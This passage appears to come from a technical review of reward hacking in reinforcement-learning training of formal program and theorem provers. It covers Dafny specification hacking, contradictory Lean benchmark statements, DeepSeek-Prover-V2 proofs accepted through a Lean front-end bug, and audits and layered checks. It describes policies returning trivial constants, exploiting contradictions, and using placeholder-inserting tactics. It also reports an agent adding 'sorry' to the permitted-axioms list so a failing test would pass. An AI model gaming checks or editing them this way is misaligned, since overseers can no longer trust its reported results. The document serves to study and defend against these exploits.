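method solve(...) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The task, Cowbell Packing, has an English description that calls for a real computation, but its postcondition requires only a non-negative number. A program that skips the computation and returns any such number can therefore pass both the verifier and an integrity audit.

### A rising reward

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 618 Dafny tasks and held out 265 for testing. The tasks come from the large collection in *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), where "vericoding" means writing verified code from a specification. They began as programming exercises in the APPS dataset, and language models wrote their specifications. Bursuc and colleagues generated 883 APPS tasks in Dafny and kept 677 after compiling and checking them. Tan's two sets also total 883,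 so the run probably included the 206 rejected tasks.

A program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it built but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. It also earned 0 if it changed a precondition or postcondition, or contained `assume false` or `{:verify false}`, which turns verification off.

| Point in training | Mean reward, training tasks | Mean reward, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | not given | 0.022 |
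| Step 430 (best) | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| Step 500 (end) | 0.752 | 0.539 |

The thesis's abstract gives this as a rise from 2.2% to 58.1%. These percentages are mean rewards, which include the 0.1 for programs that only build, so they can overstate the verification rate. If every program that failed to verify had at least built, a mean of 0.581 would correspond to 53% verified, so the true rate is between 53% and 58% at step 430, and between 49% and 54% at the end.

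Toward the end of training, reward kept rising on the training tasks but fell on the held-out tasks. An average reward can't show whether the policy is solving problems or exploiting them, so Tan read the programs logged at each checkpoint for five of the held-out tasks.

These programs soon became short and then barely changed from one checkpoint to the next. Tan takes this as a sign of exploitation, but what the programs contain is better evidence, because a policy that had learned the correct one-line answer to an easy task would produce the same pattern.

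### What the policy had learned to write

Besides the constant answer to Cowbell Packing, the logs contain a task whose specification gives the solution away. It asks for the remaining area of a farm and includes this helper function, condensed here:

```
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int
{ a * b - a - b + 1 }
```

The postcondition requires the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, and the policy's whole program was `result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);`. Tan counts this as specification hacking too, although the program is correct and usable. Training suffers because the policy gets full reward for copying the function call from the postcondition.

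Bursuc and colleagues partly block this with ghost functions, which a Dafny specification can use but compiled code can't call, but the policy can still copy the formula from the function's body. According to *WybeCoder* (2026), such leaks are common in the Verina benchmark, and the proof then reduces to reflexivity. *WybeCoder* keeps these specifications unchanged but requires an imperative program, so copying the specification's function no longer counts as an answer.

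The remaining pattern, a drift toward templates that build but do not verify, comes from the reward rather than the tasks. These templates earn 0.1. GRPO ignores the scale of rewards, so when only one program in a group builds and none verifies, that program gets as large an advantage as a lone verified program would. Impossible specifications make this worse because 0.1 is the most a program can earn on them without reward hacking.

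Tan gives no frequencies for these patterns in the first run, and five tasks out of 265 are too few to estimate them. The closest figures come from Bursuc and colleagues, who inspected five successful outputs for each language and source in their collection. About 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. The sample gives every source equal weight, so it is weak evidence about APPS in particular. The models in that study had no special training for these tasks, and they also gave trivial solutions when the specification allowed them.

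### Filtering the tasks

Tan responded by removing the bad tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated all 2,334 Dafny tasks from 0 to 3 for difficulty, for faithfulness to the English description, and for how much of the solution the specification leaks. The filter allowed slight leaks and kept 1,149 tasks. It kept 196 of the 677 APPS tasks (29%), the smallest share of any source. Some of the rejected tasks were just too easy, so by this model's ratings, at most 71% of the APPS tasks were badly stated.

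A new run on the filtered tasks did much worse. Its held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. Tan concludes that filtering made the reward more faithful but also sparser, because more groups had no successes.

That is plausible, but the second run also drew on seven new sources, used harder tasks and required a different output format. The fall in reward therefore doesn't measure how much of the first run's success came from exploits. Scoring the first policy separately on held-out tasks that pass the filter and on those that fail it would give a better estimate.

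The logs show that the policy earned full reward for returning a constant, but not which change to the reward or the data would have prevented it. A stronger postcondition would stop `result := 0` from verifying, but the policy might then earn no reward on that task and learn nothing from it. Finding out whether the 0.1 reward caused the build-only templates would require repeating the run without it.

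A later run has the same limit, even though its logs are large enough to support counts. Tan trained a 30-billion-parameter model that could make up to four attempts per task and was shown the verifier's errors after each failure. The share of held-out tasks it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. In the abstract, Tan instead compares the 31.1% with 9.7%, the smaller model's final reward with one attempt. The first attempt failed in 558 of 800 logged training episodes, and in 293 of those the model later submitted an empty or nearly empty program.

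Partial credit might explain part of this, since an empty body often builds. In one logged episode, the second attempt was an empty body that built and so qualified for the 0.1 partial credit. But the third and fourth attempts contained even less and did not build, so partial credit can't be the whole explanation.

### Theorems proved from their own contradictions

When the task is to prove a given theorem, a bad assumption can do the same damage as a weak postcondition. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so a prover can ignore the conclusion and derive a contradiction, and Lean's kernel is right to accept the proof. Lean users found a case in miniF2F:

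```
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
  (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
  ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25 := by sorry
```

The original problem uses the fourth root of 11. But Lean treats the exponent `1 / 4` as natural-number division, which rounds down to 0. Since 11 to the power 0 is 1, and 1 to any power is 1, the assumption `h` reduces to 1 = 1/5, which is false. The single step `norm_num at h`, which simplifies the numbers in `h`, completes the proof.

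The case came up in May 2025 in *ProverBench*, a forum discussion started by Rute (2025). Thomas Zhu reported there that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had proved the theorem from its contradiction, while another model, Kimina-Prover, had not solved it. Zhu suggested that reinforcement learning might have taught DeepSeek's model to recognize and exploit such errors. Training would certainly reward that, but one theorem isn't enough to tell whether the model learned an exploit or was just applying ordinary skill at simplifying assumptions.

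The thread's main subject was ProverBench, a benchmark that DeepSeek had just released. Roughly a third of its problems contained axioms, some of them false. One problem concerns a particular linear function $T$ with $T(1,0) = 3$, but the benchmark declared `T` as a variable and then stated `axiom T10 : T (1, 0) = 3`. In Lean, that axiom applies to every linear function of that type. For the zero function, it gives 0 = 3. A rule against new axioms doesn't help, because this one was part of the task. The integrity audit by Ma and colleagues, for example, permits any assumption that was already in the task.

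*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a subtler contradiction in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The theorem concerns an infinite word that repeats with minimal period $N$, and the Lean version assumes that no number smaller than $N$ is a period. This contradicts the fact that Lean counts 0 as a period of every word, since shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. A model used the contradiction to prove the theorem. Restricting the assumption to positive numbers fixes the statement.

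### How common the defects are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with machine-checked evidence that the problem was defective. The table lists some of the versions.

| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Certified defects | Axioms | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
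| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 | 0 | 55 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 | 199 | 5 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| miniF2F, early Lean 4 version | 488 | 79 | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| miniF2F, later version of the same | 488 | 135 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These totals count a problem once for each version that contains it. Half of the certified defects are apparently the axioms in ProverBench, and not all of those axioms are contradictory. Zhu pointed out that some only restate part (a) of a problem for use in part (b). So 398 is not the number of theorems that a policy could prove from a contradiction.

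Most of the other findings are warnings about Lean's arithmetic, where dividing by zero and subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers both give 0. When a statement contains a division, the checker tries to prove from the assumptions that the divisor isn't zero, and warns if it can't. The team labeled 55 of these arithmetic warnings by hand and found that 42 were real problems. The later version of miniF2F has more findings than the early one but fewer certified defects, which is another reason not to treat the number of findings as an error rate.

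The checkers can't compare a statement with its English source. The team tried using language models for this on 92 problems, asking about six types of error in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning, found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its reports were correct. A filter that relied on such reports would throw away many good tasks. Tan's filter also relied on a language model, though it used a different one and was for Dafny.

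Defects in task statements can lower scores as well as raise them. The team selected 20 unprovable statements and corrected them by hand. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. In training, an unprovable statement wastes attempts, and a prover can earn a reward on it only by exploiting a flaw in the checker.

### Checking tasks before training

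The most direct test for a false statement is to try to prove its negation. In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) searched for a proof and a disproof of each machine-translated statement at the same time, and stopped both searches as soon as either succeeded. They did this because at least 20% of their statements were wrong even after filtering, and searching for proofs of those wasted computation.

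Xin and colleagues describe the second search as keeping the assumptions and negating the conclusion, which can fail to disprove a false statement. For example, it is false that $n^2 > n$ for every natural number $n$. If $n$ stays among the assumptions, the second search has to prove that $n^2 \le n$ for every $n$, which is also false, so neither search can succeed. Negating the whole statement instead requires only one counterexample, such as $n = 1$.

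*A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) recommends this second form to its prover, which may submit a disproof instead of a proof. Contradictory assumptions can't produce a false disproof in this form, because they make the original theorem true. If training rewards disproofs, the prover can also earn the reward honestly on a false task by disproving it.

Someone or something must still suspect that a statement is false before disproving it. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project on statistical learning theory in Lean, reports three false statements that survived repeated review by AI agents. The agents kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. The project recommends rechecking a statement when its proof stays unfinished.

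Contradictory assumptions need a separate test. Xin and colleagues replaced the conclusion with `False` and asked their model to prove it. One of their translated problems assumed that every complex number $z$ satisfies $z^2 = -1$, $z^3 = -1$ and $z^6 = 1$. Setting $z = 1$ refutes this, and the model proved `False` in one line. The same test would have caught the miniF2F theorem. DeepSeek used such tests in 2024, and Rute was surprised that it seemed not to have applied them to ProverBench.

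Finding values that satisfy all the assumptions shows that they are consistent. Failing to prove `False` from them isn't enough, since the prover may be too weak to find a contradiction. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a system, LeetProof, that finds such values for programs by checking that each test input satisfies the precondition.

LeetProof also looks for weak postconditions. It takes an input with a known correct output, changes the output slightly, and checks whether the postcondition still accepts it. For Cowbell Packing, it could change a correct answer of 7 to 8, and the postcondition `result >= 0` would accept both. The check assumes that each input has only one correct output, so it would wrongly flag a task that accepts several. On Verina, it found 13 faulty specifications in nine minutes. An automated prover helped raise the total to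 16 out of 189, including 12 postconditions that were too weak. Wang and colleagues used Verina as their outside benchmark, so a few of the reference specifications they tested against may have been wrong.

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to mathematics. If a problem has only one answer but Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement is unfaithful to the problem.

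A simpler precaution is to run trivial solutions against every task before training. For Dafny, these could be a few constants, an empty body, and a call to any function that the postcondition mentions. Ten such programs for each of the 883 APPS tasks would need 8,830 verifier calls, about 4% of the roughly 200,000 that Tan's first run made. If a trivial program verifies, someone should read the task, because it may be badly stated or may just have a simple answer.

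*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) runs its own model on the theorems before reinforcement learning and drops any that the model proves more than three times. This is meant to concentrate training on hard problems, but it also removes theorems whose assumptions contain a contradiction that the model finds easily. Theorems where the model finds the contradiction only once or twice remain, and training can amplify those exploits. *Aristotle* (2025) instead filters the proofs used for training. It drops trivial proofs and, where the dataset includes a proof in ordinary language, uses a judge to drop formal proofs that don't follow it. A proof that only derives a contradiction from the assumptions should fail that comparison.

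## Audits of proofs that the checker accepted

Lean correctly accepts a proof that uses a contradiction in the task. But a training system can also credit a proof that Lean never finished checking, even when the statement is sound. DeepSeek's training system did this with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and Lean users found the mistake a day after DeepSeek released the models in April 2025.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

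*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) trained two provers, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. For each hard theorem, a general model first planned a Lean proof as a series of lemmas, with `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof. A small prover then tried to prove the lemmas one by one. If it proved them all, the team assembled the complete proof and used it for fine-tuning.

The team then trained the policy with GRPO, using 32 attempts per theorem. A proof earned 1 if the system recorded it as verified and 0 otherwise. Because the policy's proofs often departed from the plan, the team added a consistency reward early in training, which penalized proofs that left out planned lemmas. Ren and colleagues say that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps, but they give no figures. The consistency reward compares a proof with its plan, not with the English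 problem, and it doesn't test whether the lemmas are really proved.

Both models can either write Lean code directly or reason in words first. The table shows how many of the 658 university competition problems in PutnamBench each model solved, with 1,024 attempts per problem.

| Mode | 7B model | 671B model |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 23 | 16 |
| Reasoning first | 11 | 49 |

In code-only mode, the small model unexpectedly solved 13 problems that the large model had not solved, although the large model did better on ProofNet in both modes. Ren and colleagues traced the 13 solutions to an unusual technique for problems about the sizes of finite sets, which the large model never used. They presented the technique as a skill discovered by reinforcement learning and printed two of the proofs in an appendix.

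The next day, in a forum thread started by Jiang (2025), *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, Wang Jingting pointed out that both proofs relied on a search tactic and otherwise proved almost nothing. The tactic, meant for interactive use, looks for a library lemma that fits the current goal. If it finds none, it fills the gap with a placeholder so that the author can continue.

Lean normally warns about the placeholder, but Rute (2025) explains in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, had a bug in its front end, which reads files and reports problems. Under certain conditions, the front end gave no warning, did not record the theorem and never passed it to the kernel. DeepSeek's system accepted the proof because Lean reported no problems. Lean users in the thread objected to calling this a soundness bug, because a soundness bug means the kernel accepts a false proof,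 and here the kernel never received one.

The bug also misled people who were looking for it. Auguste Poiroux rechecked all the published miniF2F proofs with Lean 4.9.0 and reported no problems, but Pietro Monticone then pointed out an incomplete proof among them, which the online version of Lean did flag.

Rute counted at least three affected proofs, one in miniF2F and two by the small model in PutnamBench. Lean's developers had already fixed the bug in newer versions, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues list every version before 4.20.0 as affected. The miniF2F proof was in the validation half of the benchmark, so the headline score of 88.9% on the test half didn't change. The large model's PutnamBench count dropped from 49 to 47 in the comparison table of *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), which gives no reason. The two known PutnamBench exploits can't explain that drop because they came from the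 small model.

### Whether training taught the exploit

The reward favored the exploit. An unfinished proof that passed earned 1, and if it was the only pass among 32 attempts, GRPO gave it an advantage of about 5.6. *LeanTree* (2025), a paper on a proof-search tool, suggests that the small model may have learned to exploit the search tactic while the large one did not.

There is also indirect evidence that at least one false proof entered the training data. The affected miniF2F theorem states that non-negative numbers whose product is 1 have a sum at least as large as their count. Ren and colleagues say they collected all but two of the validation proofs during training and found those two later, both for problems from the AIME contest. The affected theorem isn't an AIME problem, so the system very probably accepted its proof during training. The training procedure added accepted proofs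 to the fine-tuning data for the next round.

The small model could also have learned this pattern just by imitating false proofs. Its surprising PutnamBench results came from its code-only mode, which was fine-tuned on accepted proofs, while Ren and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a way of improving the reasoning mode. However, the large model also trained on accepted code-only proofs and did not develop the pattern.

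Nobody outside DeepSeek can say what the policy was attempting. Rute noted that the reasoning behind the proofs, which was not public, might have treated the step as legitimate. In code-only mode, the model writes no separate reasoning to examine. In the miniF2F proof, the model used the search tactic in place of a proof of a true and relevant inequality, which is consistent with a real attempt that failed and was rewarded by accident. Measuring the effect of reinforcement learning would require sampling the small model before and after that stage and counting the unfinished proofs that Lean 4.9.0 accepts.

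### An audit of published proofs

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, 2026) audited the proofs that three teams released. Its software lists the axioms behind each proof, looks for banned tactics, tries to refute the statement with a counterexample, and scores how well the Lean statement matches the English one.

The audit covered 635 miniF2F proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. None contained `sorry` or depended on an invented axiom. The April paper by Ren and colleagues reported 439 DeepSeek proofs, one more than the audit included, so DeepSeek may have withdrawn the faulty one.

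Eleven Kimina proofs failed a stricter version of the axiom check because they used `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on compiled code. GasStationManager (2025), in the forum discussion *A more robust RL pipeline?*, had also counted eleven such proofs a year earlier with a different tool, and found that one used the tactic only to count a small set. That use is harmless, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that compiler bugs have allowed proofs of `False`, so rewarding a policy for using the tactic is risky.

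The matching score flagged 15.2% of the miniF2F test statements. That is close to the 16.4% error rate that experts found for *ReForm*, but the score and the experts may have flagged different statements. These faults are in the benchmark's statements, which a prover has to accept as written.

The third release, from Goedel-Prover-V2, could not be audited because the files described as its miniF2F proofs contained the original problems, each still ending in `sorry`.

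Published proofs are a favorable sample, because developers choose what to release and can remove known mistakes. The clean result for DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence of how often the model produces unfinished proofs that pass the checker.

### An audit of newly generated proofs

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran three provers and audited every proof that their system accepted. They compared two ways of using a fixed number of attempts. In the simple method, the model writes complete proofs independently. In tree search, the model proposes plans in ordinary language, writes proofs that follow them, and makes more attempts with the plans that score best. The score combines the share of proofs that Lean accepts with a language model's rating of the plan.

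During the search, a proof passed if it compiled and a check for `sorry` found nothing. Afterwards, Vamshi and Yang listed the axioms each accepted proof depended on and removed the proofs that relied on `sorryAx`. The table shows how many of 659 PutnamBench problems DeepSeek's 7B model appeared to solve and how many still counted as solved after the audit.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted | After the audit | Removed |
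|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

With independent proofs, raising the number of attempts from 32 to 128 seemed to solve five more problems, but only one of those five solutions passed the audit.

The audit also changed which model ranked higher. With tree search and 128 attempts, the DeepSeek model appeared to beat Goedel-Prover-V2-8B by 44 problems to 36. After the audit excluded proofs that depended on `sorryAx`, the DeepSeek model trailed by 25 to 36. None of the Goedel or Kimina proofs depended on `sorryAx`.

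Tree search can amplify an exploit without any training, because each false acceptance raises the score of the plan that led to it. At 128 attempts, tree search produced 2.4 times as many false solutions as independent sampling and 2.5 times as many solutions that passed the audit. At 32 attempts, it produced 2.8 times as many false solutions and 1.8 times as many that passed. These figures come from single runs with small counts, and Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the difference to the search.

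The exploit succeeded only on PutnamBench. The DeepSeek model occasionally tried the same pattern on miniF2F and two physics benchmarks, but the checker accepted none of those proofs. A test on an easier or unfamiliar benchmark could therefore have missed the problem.

These experiments used Lean 4.15.0, where the exploit still worked but behaved differently. In version 4.9.0, according to Rute, the theorem was missing from Lean's records, so asking for its axioms would have produced an error. In version 4.15.0, the theorem existed and depended on `sorryAx`. Vamshi and Yang removed a proof only if `sorryAx` appeared. That rule worked for the pattern they found, but a safer rule is to accept a proof only if the theorem exists and all its axioms are on an approved list.

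### What each layer of checking catches

The simplest audit searches the text of a proof for the placeholder `sorry`. This takes almost no compute, but it can't find a placeholder that a tactic inserts. *LeanTree* therefore bans the search tactic by default, though a list of banned tactics can be incomplete.

#### Listing the axioms

Most Lean mathematics relies on at most three standard axioms. The command `#print axioms` shows whether a theorem depends on anything else:

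```
'finished' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
'unfinished' depends on axioms: [propext, sorryAx]
```

The list shows any placeholders or invented axioms a proof uses, and whether the proof relies on the compiler. Rute concluded that this check would have exposed DeepSeek's false proofs, because Lean would have reported that the theorem did not exist.

The axiom check doesn't detect assumptions that are part of the theorem's own statement. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), a project that used AI agents to formalize a result in quantum computing, the team turned one unproved premise into an explicit hypothesis. The project relied on other checks and on mathematical review to catch such hypotheses.

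*Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), which verifies blockchain programs in Lean, reports that the command itself can also miss axioms reached through certain imported types. That project instead traced the dependencies of all 102,116 constants in its library.

An axiom check is also unreliable if the policy can edit it. In the quantum computing project, an agent trying to repair a failing test added `sorry` to the list of permitted axioms, which would have made the test pass. The project restored the strict check before merging the change. A training system should keep its checks and lists of permitted axioms where the policy can't edit them.

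#### Comparing the statement

A proof can use only standard axioms and still prove the wrong theorem. The tool Comparator guards against this by matching the theorem and its definitions against a trusted original. It also restricts the axioms a proof may use.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that Comparator does not address the bug behind DeepSeek's false proofs. That is hard to reconcile with Rute's account, in which the theorem was missing from Lean's records. A tool that checks those records for the theorem should detect its absence.

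Comparison requires a trusted Lean statement, which the task normally supplies during prover training. *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for grading Lean proofs, recommends Comparator when such a statement exists. When none exists, it allows language models to screen whether the Lean statement matches the source text, provided the models have been tested against human labels.

In advanced mathematics, the reference statement and its definitions can be long. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, discusses an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully.

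#### Checking the proof again

The tool lean4checker adds another layer by checking the compiled proof again in a separate process. It passes every recorded declaration through Lean's kernel, so it finds declarations that were recorded without the normal check. By itself it would have missed DeepSeek's false proofs, because the bug had kept those theorems out of the records.

This replay uses the same kernel as the original check, so it can't detect a bug in the kernel, whereas independent checkers use different code. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) reports that Lean's developers and the Mathlib Initiative checked the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in both ways, running it through Lean's kernel and several independent checkers. They also used Comparator and a second tool to compare the theorem with a separate statement that imports only Mathlib.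 In a separate audit, the independent kernel nanoda checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors.

Lean's kernel can also fail. In August 2026, its developers published an analysis of a soundness bug they had found in it. An independent checker would miss such a bug only if it had the same flaw or received an inaccurate copy of the proof.

| Layer | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
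| Scan for placeholders | `sorry` written in the proof | Placeholders inserted by tactics; invented axioms |
| Axiom list | Unfinished lemmas, invented axioms, trust in the compiler | Extra hypotheses; changed statements or definitions |
| Statement comparison | Missing or altered theorems; altered definitions | Mistakes in the trusted statement |
| Replay with Lean's kernel | Recorded declarations that skipped the normal check | Theorems missing from the records; bugs in the kernel |
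| Independent kernel | Bugs found only in Lean's kernel | Shared bugs; an inaccurate copy of the proof |

### The legality check in LongCat-Flash-Prover

The Meituan team added a stricter legality check to the reward for *LongCat-Flash-Prover*. The check converts the original problem and the submitted file into syntax trees and compares them. A proof earns the reward only if Lean accepts it as complete and the check finds no forbidden change.

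The team identified nine kinds of cheating in the policy's proofs. Some change the theorem or the meaning of its terms, while others add assumptions or prevent Lean from checking the theorem normally. Comparing theorem statements and listing axioms in the compiled result should catch many of these, whatever the source code looks like. The legality check works on the source code, so it depends more on the team having anticipated each trick.

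The published evidence that the stricter reward works consists of pass-rate curves from training and a comparison of models trained with the old and the stricter reward. The team interprets the curves as showing that the stricter reward suppressed cheating, but the stricter check would lower the pass rate even if the policy cheated as often as before. The comparison is better evidence, since the model trained with the stricter reward produced more valid proofs. However, the check that classed those proofs as valid was also used to train that model. The team does not report running Comparator or listing the axioms for those proofs, which could show whether the policy had moved to a trick that the parser doesn't recognize.

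The team checks Lean translations of problems for syntax and for consistency, with two language models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, voting on whether the Lean statement matches the English. It reports no ablation of either check. The policy can also call both checks as tools and revise its answer until they pass. With these tools, its CombiBench score at eight attempts per problem rose from 83% to 97%. The same two kinds of check decide the score, so some of the gain may come from finding statements that the judging models wrongly accept.

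The consistency check also affects the proving results. When it rejected a benchmark's official Lean statement, the team replaced that statement with one written by its own model. This avoids testing provers on faulty problems, but it makes the scores harder to compare with other teams' published scores on the original statements. It also means that language models determine which theorem the prover must prove.

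### Choosing checks for training

More thorough checks take longer, and a training run has to check many proofs. DeepSeek's run sampled 8,192 at each step. In the discussion that GasStationManager started, Rute proposed using a fast check for the reward, running a stricter one periodically, and requiring the strict check for all published results. GasStationManager had argued earlier for the safest possible check during training, because an exploit found afterwards can mean that most of the computation was wasted.

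A periodic audit can be small. If 1% of accepted proofs are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But audits have to be frequent, since the exploit in the Meituan run became dominant within about twenty steps.

GasStationManager also suggested adding known false statements to the training tasks. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the checker is faulty or the statement is not what people thought. Rute doubted that language models would attempt obviously false statements, so the planted ones would need to look plausible. If developers discard each model that proves a false statement, the remaining models may be those that exploit the checker only on true statements, where nobody would notice.

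A language model could instead read each accepted proof and judge whether the argument makes sense. GasStationManager tried this with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof, and both identified the unfinished step. Both also rejected a valid DeepSeek proof because they couldn't follow some of its tactics. These judgments are too unreliable to use as a reward, at least with those 2025 models, but they could help choose which accepted proofs to audit first.
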